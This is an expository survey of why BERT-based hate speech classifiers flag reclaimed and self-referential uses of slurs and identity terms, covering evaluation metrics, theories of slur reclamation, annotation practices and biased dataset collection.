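# Why BERT-based hate speech classifiers confuse hateful and self-referential uses of slurs and identity terms

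## Hate speech classifiers and the words they misread

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels or scores a text for whether it is hateful. Platforms use classifiers to moderate posts, and researchers use them to measure how much hate circulates online. Definitions of hate speech vary, but many resemble the one in *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for being part of one. Many classifiers in the research literature are built on BERT, a language model from 2018 that represents each word based on the whole text. People use words such as "queer", "gay" and "Black", and many slurs, either to attack a group or to describe themselves. Like the cruder programs that came before them, BERT-based classifiers often flag both uses.

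A typical BERT classifier flags self-descriptions such as "I'm queer and I love my life" about as often as it flags attacks on strangers such as "You are just a queer to me".

Evidence for this comes from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences with agreed labels. Röttger and colleagues ran it on two BERT classifiers, each trained on a different set of tweets. One flagged 60.4% of the sentences that used a slur hatefully and 60.5% of those that used a slur in a friendly or proud way. The other flagged 41.0% of the hateful sentences and 66.7% of the friendly or proud ones. The comparison is rough because the two groups of sentences differ in more than the speaker's intent, but the results give no sign that either classifier distinguishes the two uses. The first classifier flagged all 15 harmless sentences containing "queer", and the second flagged four of them.

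BERT is now old, and platforms are turning to large language models for moderation, but the problem persists. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight such models and found none that reliably agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs. BERT is also still in use. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested several BERT classifiers among its detectors. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on spotting reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in which 17 of 19 teams adapted a ready-made language model, most often a relative of BERT.

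### Slurs, identity terms and the people who use them

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". A slur is a word conventionally used to insult people for belonging to a group. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) points out that a slur both places a person in a group and conveys an attitude towards that group. When members of the group reclaim a slur, they still use it to place people in the group, but they replace the attitude with pride, identity or closeness. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) notes that sometimes only part of a community has reclaimed a word.

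The in-group is the set of people a term refers to, and the out-group is everyone else. Dorn and colleagues identify a slur's in-group using the neutral word for the same people, so the in-group for a slur against lesbians is lesbians. Self-referential use covers any term that speakers apply to themselves or their own group, whether or not the term is a slur, as in "as a Muslim" or "we Black women." Slurs also have harmless uses that are neither reclaimed nor self-referential, such as quotation, and deciding which uses count as hateful is a separate problem.

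### From word lists to BERT

The simplest hate speech classifier is a list of forbidden words. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started with a lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hateful, which included even "bird" and "charlie". They drew about 25,000 tweets that contained at least one of the terms, and three or more crowd workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. By majority vote, only 5% were hate speech, while 76% were offensive but not hateful. A moderator who removed every tweet with a listed word as hate speech would therefore have been wrong about 19 times in 20.

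Classifiers of that period improved on word lists by learning weights for many words and short phrases from labelled examples, but they still largely ignored how those words and phrases were arranged in a text. "Queer" contributed the same weight wherever it appeared, unless the classifier had also learned a weight for the phrase around it.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) offered a way past this in *BERT*. Their program, also called BERT, first cuts a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It places an extra token called CLS (for "classification"), which stands for no word, in front of them. BERT then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of its two standard versions. At first, this vector encodes little more than the token's identity and position.

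Twelve layers revise the vectors in turn. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes, for every token, how much weight to give the tokens to its left and right, and mixes in their information in those proportions. By the last layer, the vector for "queer" in "I'm queer and I love my life" can carry information from "I'm" and "love", and in the attack it can carry information from "you" and "just", so the same word has a different vector in each post. The CLS token passes through the same layers, so its final vector, C, can draw on the whole post.

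The decision itself uses only C. A last layer holds 768 weights for each possible label, multiplies them with the numbers in C and adds up the products. This gives one score for "hate" and one for "not hate", which a standard formula (the softmax) turns into a probability:

P(hate) = exp(score for hate) / [exp(score for hate) + exp(score for not hate)]

If the probability passes a threshold, commonly 0.5, the classifier flags the post.

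All these weights come from two rounds of training. The first, pretraining, uses 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the model to better predict the originals from the surrounding text. The model also practices predicting whether one passage followed another in the source. No one labels any text as hateful at this stage. The model learns which words tend to appear together, and in what constructions.

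Fine-tuning then turns the general model into a classifier. Developers add the last layer, feed in posts that people have labelled, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. For two labels the new layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also changes the roughly 110 million weights set during pretraining. Devlin and colleagues remark that C is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before this step. What it represents afterwards depends on the labelled posts. If the presence of "queer" predicts the label well enough in those posts, fine-tuning may do little to make the classifier use subtler cues, however much context the other vectors contain.

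In 2019, though, researchers had good reason to be optimistic about BERT. Labelled examples of hate speech were scarce, and surface features such as word counts missed much of a sentence's meaning. A model already trained on billions of words of ordinary English might need only a modest number of labelled tweets to distinguish an insult from a self-description. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2019) tested BERT for these reasons in *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection*.

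### Counting the errors

To say whether such a classifier works, researchers compare its output with human labels. Take an imaginary test on 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 70 out of 160, or 44%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.54 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

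The same measures apply to the harmless class if "not flagged" is treated as the answer to find, and its F1 is 0.93. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, 0.73 here, and it counts both classes equally although one is nine times the size of the other. Many papers instead report an average weighted by class size, which the larger class dominates and which would be about 0.89 for these counts.

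None of these figures shows which harmless posts the classifier flags. Suppose ten of the 900 harmless posts are self-descriptions with an identity term, and the classifier flags all ten. Its false positive rate on self-descriptions would be 100%, compared with 10% overall. If the developers fixed only those ten errors, macro-F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.75. Similarly, the classifier that flagged all 15 harmless uses of "queer" in HateCheck had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on ordinary test tweets.

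A low false positive rate also proves little by itself, since a classifier that flags nothing has a rate of zero. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a dataset of harmless examples of queer slang. HateBERT, a relative of BERT, flagged 31% of the examples as toxic, while a simpler classifier that developers use to filter training data for language models flagged 8%. The simpler classifier made fewer mistakes, but the examples contain no hate speech, so these results don't show how much of it either classifier would catch.

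### What the early error analyses found

Davidson and colleagues also trained an older kind of classifier, which weighs phrases, on their tweets. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but its F1 for the hate class was only 0.51, with precision of 0.44 and recall of 0.61. The hate class scored lower because it was much smaller, with only about 1,400 tweets against more than 19,000 offensive ones. The classifier mistook only about 5% of the offensive tweets for hate, but that came to some 960 tweets, more than the 870 or so hateful tweets it correctly identified.

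They then read the misclassified tweets. Many of those wrongly labelled as hate contained several slurs, typically the b-word and the variant of the n-word that ends in "-a", in what looked like everyday talk between acquaintances. Others quoted rap lyrics. One tweet wrongly labelled as hateful or offensive praised an actor and went on, "As a gay man it's awesome to see an openly queer actor". It contains two identity terms, one of which the writer applies to himself, and nothing hostile. The classifier also tended to miss hateful tweets that contained no slur or curse.

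Mozafari and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Davidson tweets and on a second collection labelled for racism and sexism. On the second collection, their best version reached a weighted F1 of 88%, compared with 80% for the best earlier result they cite. On the Davidson tweets, weighted F1 rose only from 90% to 92%, and the higher score did not mean better recognition of hate. The new classifier labelled 63% of the hateful tweets as merely offensive, so its recall for hate was at most 37%, compared with 61% for the older model. The older model's figure is probably too high, because Davidson and colleagues appear to have tested it on tweets it had already trained on, and the BERT figure is based on only 142 hateful tweets.

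The BERT classifier marked as offensive a tweet that welcomed superhero films starring a woman, a person of colour and an actor who identifies as "queer". The older classifier had also misclassified a tweet about much the same news. In the second collection, only two test tweets that annotators had labelled racist were classified as sexist. One mentioned people selling their daughters, and the other mentioned the oppression of women and banning the burka. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that words associated with women led the classifier to choose "sexism". The annotators considered both tweets hateful, so the classifier was wrong only about the type of hate, but single words influenced it in the same way.

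They mostly blame the data. The lexicon had brought in many tweets in African American English, and annotators had often marked a disrespectful word as hateful or offensive without considering who was speaking. They say BERT's general knowledge of English helped it overcome bad labels, and cite a tweet about "subhuman trash" that annotators had labeled harmless and BERT flagged as hate. But Davidson and colleagues report that their own classifier, which had no pretraining, flagged the same tweet, which weakens the example. The paper prints ten errors without counting how often each type occurs, so it shows that BERT makes these mistakes but not what share of its errors they account for.

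### Who bears the cost

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, examined which tweets such errors affect. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson tweets and another on a different collection, then applied both to 50,000 tweets that a dialect model had rated as very likely African American English. The first classifier labelled 28% of them offensive and 0.9% hateful. The second labelled 20% abusive and 5.4% hateful.

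To find out what drove the labels, the researchers took about 6,000 tweets with swear words, among which they counted reclaimed slurs, and replaced each such word with a milder one of similar meaning. For example, "Nah you my man bruh" replaced a version with the n-word. The second classifier labeled 27.9% of the original tweets hateful, but only 5.5% of the edited ones. The share that the first classifier labeled "offensive" fell from 96% to 64%. Grammar mattered far less. Tweets with habitual "be", or with forms such as "finna" and "ain't", received much the same labels as the rest.

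The drop in "hateful" labels is more informative, because the Davidson scheme counts almost any profanity as offensive and much of the 96% therefore follows from the definition. No one had labelled the 50,000 tweets for hate. Because the tweets had survived Twitter's moderation, Harris and colleagues infer that few were hateful. The swaps were also imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The researchers also could not see Twitter's own moderation system, so the figures describe how research classifiers behave, not which posts Twitter took down.

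Within those limits, the study shows that Black users stand to lose from false alarms. If a platform acts on those alarms, these users lose posts or accounts for talking as they usually do, and a classifier that treats the n-word the same way whoever uses it penalises the people the word was made to insult. Queer users face the same problem. Dorn and colleagues tested five language models on harmless and harmful uses of LGBTQ+ slurs. The models performed worst, with an F1 of 0.24 or less, on posts whose wording suggested that the author belonged to the group the slur targets.

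The groups whose posts are wrongly flagged are also the targets of the hate that classifiers miss. Raising a platform's threshold to spare self-descriptions lets more attacks through, but lowering it to catch them silences more of the people under attack. Harris and colleagues add that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBT people also face abuse from within the Black community, and that abuse in African American English is harder to pick out when a classifier also flags a large share of ordinary posts in the dialect.

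## Deciding which uses of a term are hateful

People must decide which uses of a term are hateful before they can tell whether a classifier has wrongly flagged a post. A slur or identity term can be harmless for different reasons. It may have another dictionary sense, the writer may be mentioning it without applying it to anyone, or the writer may belong to the group it names. Polysemy, the property of a word that has several related meanings, explains only the first of these. A classifier needs different information to recognize each case.

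### Senses, mentions and speakers

In British English, the short form of the f-slur is an everyday word for a cigarette. The b-word can mean a female dog or, as a verb, to complain. Car enthusiasts use the t-slur as short for "transmission", and skateboarders use it for "transition", the curved part of a ramp. For *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) collected about 40,000 Reddit comments containing the f-slur, the n-word or the t-slur. The word had an unrelated meaning in nearly 2,000 of them, and the t-slur accounted for 96% of these.

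Classifiers still get such cases wrong, even though BERT should handle them well because it takes the surrounding words into account, and a word such as "smoking" or "gearbox" usually shows which sense is meant. Chance and colleagues compared the judgments of LGBTQ+ annotators with scores from Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a text is. One post read "Smoking 20 [f-slur]s at once is insanity". Perspective's score for "identity attack", on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post if an in-group member had written it. The likely cause is that the British sense was rare in Perspective's training data. If so, more examples of it would help.

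Mentions are harder to recognise. "Queer people live here" uses the word "queer", while "'queer' has five letters" only mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied this distinction in counter-speech, where people answer hateful or false statements and often repeat part of them. One reply in their data begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy". Without the first three words, this would be the hateful statement itself. Across 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, the longest run of words shared by both averaged 3.4 words. Quotation marks would make mentions easier to recognise, but people often leave them out when writing informally online.

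People also mention slurs when they ask others not to use them, or when they describe being called one. Kurrek and colleagues found that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.95 to a comment objecting that the t-slur "is a slur and youre ignorant as hell", and 0.89 to a comment in which someone recalled a stranger shouting a slur at them.

Gligorić and colleagues tested a hate speech classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It labelled 18% of the counter-speech as hateful and missed 27% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, then among the strongest language models, mislabelled 9% of the counter-speech and missed 20% of the hateful statements. The samples were small, with margins of error between five and ten percentage points. The posts also mostly repeated hateful claims rather than slurs, so the error rates for slurs could well differ.

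Some philosophers think that even mentioning a slur is harmful. Cepollaro and Zeman (2020), in *The Challenge from Non-Derogatory Uses of Slurs*, describe the "prohibitionist" view of Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore, who hold that merely producing the word gives offence and that quotation marks can't prevent it. Cepollaro and Zeman also report experiments in which people rated insults with and without a reporting verb. Participants found a speaker who said "Mary said that Lila is a [slur]" less offensive than one who said "Lila is a [slur]", but still somewhat offensive. Jeshion (2025) continues the debate in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, replying to a book by Una Stojnić and Lepore, who argue that existing theories struggle to explain why words that merely sound like slurs can offend.

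The cues a classifier should use depend on whether its label is meant to track offence or hate. If any occurrence of a slur counts as offensive, a word list is enough. But under a definition like HateCheck's, which requires abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, reporting an insult isn't hateful, even if the word offends readers.

In the remaining posts, the writer does apply the slur to someone, with its usual reference, and whether it insults anyone depends on who is speaking. In an example from the philosopher Claudia Bianchi, two gay friends are talking about a new colleague, and one says, "I'm sure Tom is a [f-slur]." Between the friends this is a joke at the expense of homophobes, but from a hostile colleague it would be an attack on Tom.

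Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, conclude from cases like this that offensiveness is not a property of words but a relation between the speaker, the person addressed, the group named and anyone else who sees the message. Their main example is drag queens, who trade insults and slurs partly to learn to withstand real abuse. On Twitter, strangers see these exchanges without knowing the conventions behind them, a problem known as context collapse. Newcomers to the community may also mistake the banter for malice.

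Díaz and colleagues don't think agreement between the two speakers is enough to make such language acceptable, since two homophobes could agree to exchange slurs about gay people. A moderator would also have to consider how the exchange affects the people it refers to, which is hard for a program that receives only one short post.

### Does a reclaimed slur have a new meaning?

Philosophers disagree about what happens to a slur's meaning when its targets reclaim it. Jeshion (2020) proposed a polysemy account, in which a reclaimed slur acquires a second conventional meaning. As Jusińska (2021) summarises the process in *Slur Reclamation*, the slur at first has only its derogatory convention. Some speakers then break that convention on purpose, others imitate them, and eventually a new convention takes hold. The old meaning may survive beside the new one or disappear.

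Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, as with "queer" and "Black", members of a group use the word publicly to express pride in belonging to the group, and present the word as a suitable name for it. Outsiders may then use the word too. In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression. They don't offer it to outsiders, who generally may not use it.

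On this account, classifying a pride-reclaimed word resembles deciding whether a word means "cigarette" or is an insult. Anyone can use the new sense, and it appears in its own typical phrases, such as "the queer community", so the classifier can often recognize it without knowing who wrote the post. An insular term is harder to classify because a friendly phrase that is fine from one speaker is unacceptable from another.

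Anderson and Lepore use that restriction to object to polysemy. They argue that if a slur had a second, inoffensive meaning, anyone should be able to use it, just as anyone can use "bank" to mean the side of a river. Valtonen (2025), in *Reclamation and the Epistemic Objectionability of Slurs*, answers that the targeted group has the authority to grant or refuse others access to the new meaning. That is a reasonable account of the social rule, but it means that identifying the sense of the word won't always settle whether a use is acceptable. The classifier would also need information about whether the speaker had permission.

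Bianchi's echoic account, from 2014, explains reclaimed uses without giving the slur a second meaning. A speaker who reclaims a slur echoes the way bigots use it while making clear that he or she rejects their attitude, much as in irony. When Al calls Tom the f-slur, he asserts that Tom is gay but mocks the idea that gay people deserve contempt. This explains the restriction on outsiders, because the irony works only if listeners can recognise it, and belonging to the group is strong evidence that the speaker doesn't share the bigot's view. An outsider may reject that view just as sincerely but be unable to make this obvious to everyone who overhears.

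If Bianchi is right, a classifier has to detect the writer's attitude, because hateful and self-referential uses of a term don't differ in sense. People convey attitudes largely through tone of voice, facial expression and what their listeners already know about them, and a written post preserves little of this.

Jeshion objects that echoing a slur leaves its meaning as a weapon intact, so echoing can't explain how a word like "queer" became neutral. Bianchi accepts that "gay" and "queer" no longer need irony and that widespread echoic use can change a word's meaning, but Jusińska points out that Bianchi doesn't explain how this happens. Jusińska proposes treating the two accounts as stages of one process. In her account, members of the group first echo the insult, then begin to identify with the defiant use of it, and others in the group copy them. Outsiders may later adopt the new meaning,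 leave it to the group or turn it into something else.

The history of "queer" fits this fairly well. Activists at the 1990 Pride parade in New York handed out a flyer headed "Queers Read This", which urged readers to take up the word as a form of resistance and declared straight people the enemy. The wider public later adopted "queer" in a much milder sense, as a synonym for "gay" or an umbrella term for LGBTQ+ people. The combined account also suggests that no single solution will suit every word. A classifier might be able to classify uses of "queer" mostly from the surrounding words, but an in-group use of the f-slur may look the same in text as an attack.

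None of these accounts translates directly into labels. When Chance and colleagues asked members of the targeted groups to sort posts into Jeshion's categories of pride reclamation and insular reclamation, or neither, agreement was close to random, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.05 and 0.18. Jeshion's categories describe the histories of words rather than single posts, so this result doesn't refute the account, but it does make the categories a poor choice for annotating training data.

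The speaker's group membership is also an imperfect guide to whether a use is hateful. *Who Reclaims Slurs?* presents evidence that outsiders can reclaim a slur, though only in special circumstances. In experiments described in a 2025 conference talk, *Don't you know that you're toxic?*, reclamation greatly weakened a slur's pejorative force but did not remove it. A "harmless" label can therefore be right about what the speaker was doing but miss part of how readers react.

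### Sorting 40,000 comments

Kurrek and colleagues turned distinctions like these into instructions that annotators could follow. They started from three categories in the philosophical literature, added a fourth after reading comments, and divided the four into twelve subcategories. A derogatory use conveys contempt for a person or group. In an appropriative use, members of the targeted group use the slur for another purpose, and it loses its derogatory force. The third category, for uses that are neither derogatory nor appropriative, covers most kinds of mention, where the slur keeps its force but the writer doesn't direct it at anyone. The remaining category, homonyms, covers unrelated meanings of the same word, such as the transmissions and skateboard ramps.

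| Category | Subcategories | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Calling someone the slur, addressing a community, the slur standing alone, sexualization, self-deprecation | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Appropriative | Reclamation | 553 | 1.4% |
| Neither | Counter-speech, direct quotation, discussion, recollection, sarcasm | 16,729 | 42.0% |
| Homonym | Unrelated meanings | 1,998 | 5.0% |

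The comments date from 2007 to 2019. The researchers searched for the three slurs and their plurals, selected 40,000 of the 2.6 million comments they found, and later discarded 189 as noise. They deliberately drew on forums that support the targeted groups, forums hostile to them and general discussion forums, so the shares in the table don't show how often Reddit users in general mean slurs as insults. Still, on this corpus a program that flagged every comment as derogatory would be wrong nearly half the time, and mentions would cause far more of its errors than reclaimed uses. When tested on 100 random comments from each category, Perspective gave reclaimed uses and mentions about the same high scores as derogatory comments.

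Only 553 comments count as appropriative, and only about 20 of those contain the n-word, or 0.16% of all the comments containing it. A likely reason is that Kurrek and colleagues searched for the spelling that ends in "-er", while the form that Black speakers have reclaimed ends in "-a", as Jusińska notes. A classifier trained on this corpus would get almost no examples of reclaimed uses of the n-word.

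Kurrek and colleagues don't count every self-referential use of a slur as reclaimed. They label self-deprecation derogatory, as in "i can agree i look like a [f-slur]", where the writer describes himself but treats the slur as an insult and gives no sign of belonging to the group. They also label sexualised uses derogatory. Dorn and colleagues, who adapted this taxonomy for their own dataset, widened the sexualised subcategory to include uses that don't demean anyone, and their annotators never judged such posts harmful when they assumed the author was in-group. A post such as "i love being a himbo [slur]" could therefore be derogatory in one dataset and harmless in the other, and a classifier trained on the first would look biased when tested on the second.

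### What the text alone can't settle

If the right label depends on the author, a classifier that sees only the text will make mistakes even if everyone agrees on the categories. The annotations in QueerReclaimLex, a dataset by Dorn and colleagues, can be used to estimate roughly how many. Annotators judged each post twice, and called 15.5% of posts harmful when they assumed the author was in-group and 82.4% when they assumed the author was out-group.

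Take 1,000 posts with these rates. From outsiders 824 would be harmful, and from insiders 155. The two judgments agree as often as possible if all 155 are among the 824. Even then, the label changes with the author for 824 − 155 = 669 posts, or about 67%:

| Posts | From an in-group author | From an out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 669 | Harmless | Harmful |
| 176 | Harmless | Harmless |

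Now suppose that each post appears twice, once from an in-group author and once from an out-group author. The classifier receives the same text both times and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong about one copy of each of the 669 posts. That is at least 669 errors in 2,000 posts, or about a third. If a share p of authors is in-group, whatever the post, the lowest possible error rate is

0.669 × min(p, 1 − p)

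where min(p, 1 − p) is the smaller of the two shares. The minimum comes from missing information and not from any weakness in BERT, so a larger model or a careful human reader would face it too.

If only 10% of authors are in-group, the minimum error rate falls to 6.7%, but a classifier would reach it by flagging every post whose label depends on the author. It would make no mistakes on posts by outsiders but would wrongly flag 79% of harmless posts by insiders (669 of every 845).

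The calculation rests on several assumptions, including that both percentages describe the same posts. The published sets of labels differ in size, with 752 for in-group authors and 641 for out-group authors, but this matters little. If the smaller set lies entirely within the larger, the label still changes for at least 64% of the posts in the smaller set. The calculation also treats the labels as certain, but annotators could mark a post as uncertain and did so more often for out-group authors in several categories, including quotation and counter-speech.

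The choice of posts matters more. Dorn and colleagues based them on tweets by non-binary users that a toxicity classifier had rated highly toxic but that looked potentially harmless to a human reader. Whether a post is hateful is much more likely to depend on its author for posts like these than for random posts, even random posts that contain a slur. The figure of a third is therefore not an estimate of a platform's overall error rate.

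The definition of harm also produced part of the gap. Nine of the eleven criteria given to annotators, including pejorative use of a slur and attacks on a minority, applied only when the author was an outsider. An annotator who followed the instructions would often have had to label the same text differently depending on who wrote it. A platform could avoid this by adopting a rule that ignores who is speaking, and a text-only classifier could in principle follow that rule perfectly. But the platform would then have to either remove in-group uses along with the attacks or allow outsiders to post the same words.

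Chance and colleagues' results suggest that those instructions aren't the only reason judgments depend on the author. They asked annotators whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech if the author were in-group, and if the author were out-group. For the f-slur and the n-word, annotators tended to report fewer posts when they imagined an in-group author. The b-word didn't show this pattern, so the effect of the author's identity probably varies a good deal from word to word.

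Real posts often contain clues about their author, which is the most serious objection to the assumption that the wording reveals nothing about who wrote it. One QueerReclaimLex post says that not all members of a group write code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". Few outsiders would write this. Both annotators saw signs of an in-group author in 464 posts, more than half of the dataset.

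Clues of this kind lower the minimum considerably. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of posts contain them, that in-group members wrote 95% of those posts (hostile users can also write "us"), and that in-group and out-group members each wrote half of the rest. If labels depend on the author equally often in both sets of posts, the lowest possible error rate is 0.669 × (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 15%, which is less than half the original figure. But a classifier benefits only if it uses the clues, and the models that Dorn and colleagues tested did worst on the posts that contained them.

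When a post contains no clues to how a term is meant, the information needed to judge it lies outside the post. Kurrek and colleagues took 100 comments that annotators had labelled derogatory, all from a forum where trans people parody hostility towards themselves, and reread them with the users' histories and the surrounding threads. They disagreed with 44 of the labels. In one of the comments, a transgender user complained of being "stuck in [t-slur] reality". The proportion would presumably be lower elsewhere, since a satirical forum is an extreme case, but the annotators had been trained for the task and had read the same text.

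## Collecting and labelling the posts

How developers collect training posts and how annotators label them affect which uses of a slur or identity term a classifier flags as hateful. The collection may contain few posts in which people use these terms for themselves, and annotators may have to label those posts without knowing who wrote them.

### Searching for hate by keyword

Hateful posts are rare. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Annotators labelled 0.7% of them hateful on average, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. At the average rate, a team would have to label about 143,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) paid about $5,000 for three labels on each of about 9,700 tweets for *An Information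 Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. At that price, labelling 143,000 tweets would cost more than $70,000.

Many teams save money by collecting only posts that contain words from a list of slurs, or by collecting from forums where they expect hostility. Rahman and colleagues point out that a word list misses any hate expressed in other words. Using a word list also changes what share of the posts containing an identity term are hateful. Suppose 10,000 posts contain the word "gay" and 300 of them, or 3%, are hateful. A team searches for the f-slur, which occurs in half of the hateful posts and 1% of the harmless ones. The search returns 150 hateful posts and 97 harmless ones, so 61% of the collected posts with "gay" are hateful, and the word looks like evidence of hate even if every label is correct.

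Collecting posts from hostile forums has a similar effect for slurs, because few members of the targeted group go there to describe themselves. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) warns that a model trained mostly on posts by outsiders may classify a slur as hateful regardless of who uses it. Including friendlier forums helps only to a point, since Kurrek and colleagues did so and still found reclaimed uses in only 1.4% of the comments in their dataset.

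Collecting tweets with a word list can also make some of the listed words look harmless to a classifier. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight on the Davidson tweets. They found that "bird", "charlie" and "yankees" lowered a tweet's score for hate speech. All three were on the list used to collect the tweets. A tweet had to contain a listed word to be included, but that word didn't have to be a slur, so a tweet about a bird could be included.

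Some collections also depend on very few authors. Rahman and colleagues report that one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in a widely used dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, and that another wrote 44% of the sexist ones.

Wong (2024), in *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media*, compared two ways of collecting posts. He fine-tuned the same relative of BERT twice, once on tweets that other researchers had found with keywords, including two anti-LGBTQ+ slurs, and once on YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ videos. On test posts from their own collections, the two classifiers had macro-F1 scores of 0.83 for the tweets and 0.81 for the comments. Wong then ran both on monthly samples of 10,000 tweets from each of 12 countries. The classifier trained on YouTube comments flagged about 50 times as many tweets as the one trained on tweets.

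Wong attributes the difference to the training data and suspects that the keyword classifier relied too heavily on slurs, which were rare in the new tweets. The US samples contained the f-slur 11 times and "gay" 875 times. He considers the YouTube classifier better suited to monitoring, but most of its flags were probably false alarms. It flagged 5% to 10% of tweets, while Tonneau and colleagues found that hate against all groups combined made up less than 2% of every sample. Many of the flagged tweets contained religious words such as "god" and "bible", which were also common in the classifier's training comments. These problems were not apparent from either classifier's score on its own test posts.

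Other researchers have found that scores on research datasets overstate how well classifiers work. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, report much lower scores under realistic conditions and find the strongest bias in datasets built by targeted searches. Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers available in August 2024 using average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Average precision was 40% on research datasets and 9.4% on their random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, even if the classifier's error rates on hateful and harmless posts stay the same. But many of the harmless tweets that classifiers rated most likely to be hateful mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

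Rahman and colleagues tried to keep costs down without using a word list. They trained five kinds of classifier on five earlier datasets and ran them on a large random sample of tweets. Annotators then labelled a random selection of the tweets that at least one classifier had scored above a threshold. They judged 14.1% hateful, about 20 times the average rate in HateDay. The method still missed hate that none of the classifiers detected. But it could work well for reclaimed slurs and self-descriptions, because older classifiers wrongly flag many such posts. The posts would therefore enter the collection, and annotators could label them harmless.

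### What annotators know about the author

Annotators usually see only the text of a post, not its author's profile, the thread or the community. Tonneau and colleagues found many replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could judge them without the earlier messages. Chance and colleagues describe a post that called women the b-word and said they wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they chose opposite labels for the post's context.

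Sap and colleagues tested whether information about a tweet's author changes the tweet's label. They first used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. In the Davidson tweets, African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In another dataset, it correlated with "hateful" at 0.14, which fell to 0.05 when the researchers removed tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word, so that reclaimed slur accounted for most of the correlation.

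They then asked 334 crowd workers about 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received five sets of answers from each group. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| Information shown | "Is it offensive to you?" | "Could it offend anyone?" |
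|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the text-only group are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the "offensive to you" column.

However, besides the dialect or race, the workers were also told that words such as the "-a" form of the n-word "are considered harmless" in African American English or when Black people use them. The group that saw the author's race also read an example in which a Black user's tweet contained the word and the answer was "not toxic". Some workers may simply have followed these hints. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that a wish not to appear prejudiced may have affected the answers. Sap and colleagues also had no separate labels from speakers of the dialect, so the experiment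 shows that the labels changed but not that they became more accurate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cautions that telling annotators an author's race can encourage their prejudices.

All three groups read the same tweets, so the drop from 42.5% to 30.1% comes from what the researchers told the workers. Most datasets contain only the kind of label that the text-only group gave, and classifiers learn from those labels. Sap and colleagues trained a pre-BERT network on the Davidson tweets. It labelled 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white users. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction with all five datasets they tested.

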